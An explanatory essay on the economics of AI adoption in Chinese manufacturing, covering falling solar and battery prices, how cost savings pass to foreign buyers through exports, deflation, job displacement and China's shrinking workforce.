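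Prices have fallen sharply in two Chinese industries. Between 2023 and 2025, the value of China's solar output fell by 38 percent even though factories made more panels, according to Tian, Wright and Feng's (2026) Rhodium Group note, *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth*. The volume of lithium-ion batteries more than doubled, but their value rose by only 25 percent, so the average price must have fallen by more than a third. Investment in new capacity in the two industries fell by about half. Tian and colleagues blame oversupply and don't mention AI as a cause, but AI that lowered costs in an industry with too many factories would also push prices down.

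These industries are also too small to lift the whole economy. Tian and colleagues estimate that electric cars, batteries, solar, AI, robotics and power construction together made up 6.3 percent of GDP in 2025, up from 5.5 percent two years earlier. Over the same period, property, traditional infrastructure and petrol cars shrank from 23 to 17 percent of GDP. A large national gain from industrial AI would have to come mostly from ordinary factories that make food, steel, cloth and machinery.

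### Who benefits from cheaper exports

Some of the benefit of cheaper goods goes abroad. Suppose AI saves a Chinese factory 10 yuan on each washing machine, competition forces it to cut its price by the same amount, and it exports 40 percent of its machines. Foreign buyers then get 4 of every 10 yuan saved. National output rises by the full saving, but Chinese people's real income rises by only 60 percent of it. The factory could keep the saving on its exports if foreign buyers had no close alternative. That is more likely for a specialised machine tool than for steel, whose buyers can easily switch suppliers.

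Chinese exports and prices have moved in ways that fit this pattern. The economy grew by 5 percent in 2025 with the help of strong exports, while consumer inflation averaged zero and the broadest measure of prices kept falling, according to IANS's *IMF urges China to shift growth model, warns of downside risks* (2026). Tian and colleagues' figures show that China's GDP in current prices rose by only 7.8 percent between 2023 and 2025. Real growth was at least 5 percent a year, so prices across the economy must have fallen by more than 2 percent over those two years. These figures don't show how much of the fall reached foreign customers, or whether AI contributed.

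The counterargument is that exporters who don't cut their costs will lose customers. *AI Meets Trade* tests this by assuming that one country at a time goes without AI while all the others adopt it. The typical OECD country then gains only about 0.03 percentage points a year, because its producers' lost sales almost cancel out its savings on imports. A Chinese manufacturer may therefore be right to adopt AI even if foreign buyers receive much of the benefit. The result also suggests that American manufacturers couldn't rely on cheaper Chinese parts instead of adopting AI.

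Exports can absorb extra production only if other countries accept it. Tian and colleagues expect China to depend even more on exports, and advise trading partners that want smaller imbalances to consider broader restrictions. If those partners followed the advice, China would have to sell more of the extra goods at home.

### Jobs and a shrinking workforce

In Acemoglu's formula, a productivity gain counts in full only when the workers it frees find other jobs. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers and AI lets each make 5 percent more. If the factory can't sell more, it needs only 952 of them. The factory's productivity has risen, but the country produces nothing extra until the other 48 find work. If they spend less in the meantime, demand falls and other factories may cut their prices.

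Goldman Sachs economists warn that job losses from AI could worsen China's deflation and further weaken its economy. They point to a weak job market, with about 15 percent of young people unemployed. *IMF urges China to make more forceful efforts to boost domestic demand* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's BOFIT, reports the IMF's concern that long deflation could slow growth and make debts heavier. The IMF's preferred remedy is more consumer spending, which AI in factories does little to increase.

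Newer industries may not create enough jobs to replace the ones that disappear. Construction and property employed 87 million people in 2023, and both have since shrunk sharply. Tian and colleagues found that the median listed chip company employs 830 people, compared with 20,174 at the median listed cement company, though the chip companies pay three times as much. These job losses have little to do with AI, but they would make it harder for workers displaced by AI to find new jobs.

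Spending on AI also creates demand. The Yicai Global opinion article *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China’s GDP Growth* counts investment by AI companies and sales of new devices among AI's contributions to growth in 2025 and 2026. This growth can come before any factory becomes more productive, and it lasts only as long as companies keep spending.

In the longer term, China may have too few workers. Goldman Sachs expects the working-age population to shrink by as much as 25 percent over the next 25 years. If the same share of working-age people worked, output per worker would have to rise by about 1.2 percent a year to keep national output steady. The gains for China in *AI Meets Trade* range from 0.4 to 1 percentage point a year. The low end would offset about a third of the decline in workers, and the high end would offset most of it.

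AI could cause unemployment in China for several years and still relieve a labour shortage later. Goldman Sachs expects few job losses outside the technology industry at first, then a jump when AI is ready for mass adoption, with displaced workers taking several years to find new jobs. A factory could cut its workforce by 1 percent a year by not replacing people who retire, but it would probably have to dismiss people to cut 10 percent in a year. China's smaller workforce in 2050 would come too late to help the people dismissed.
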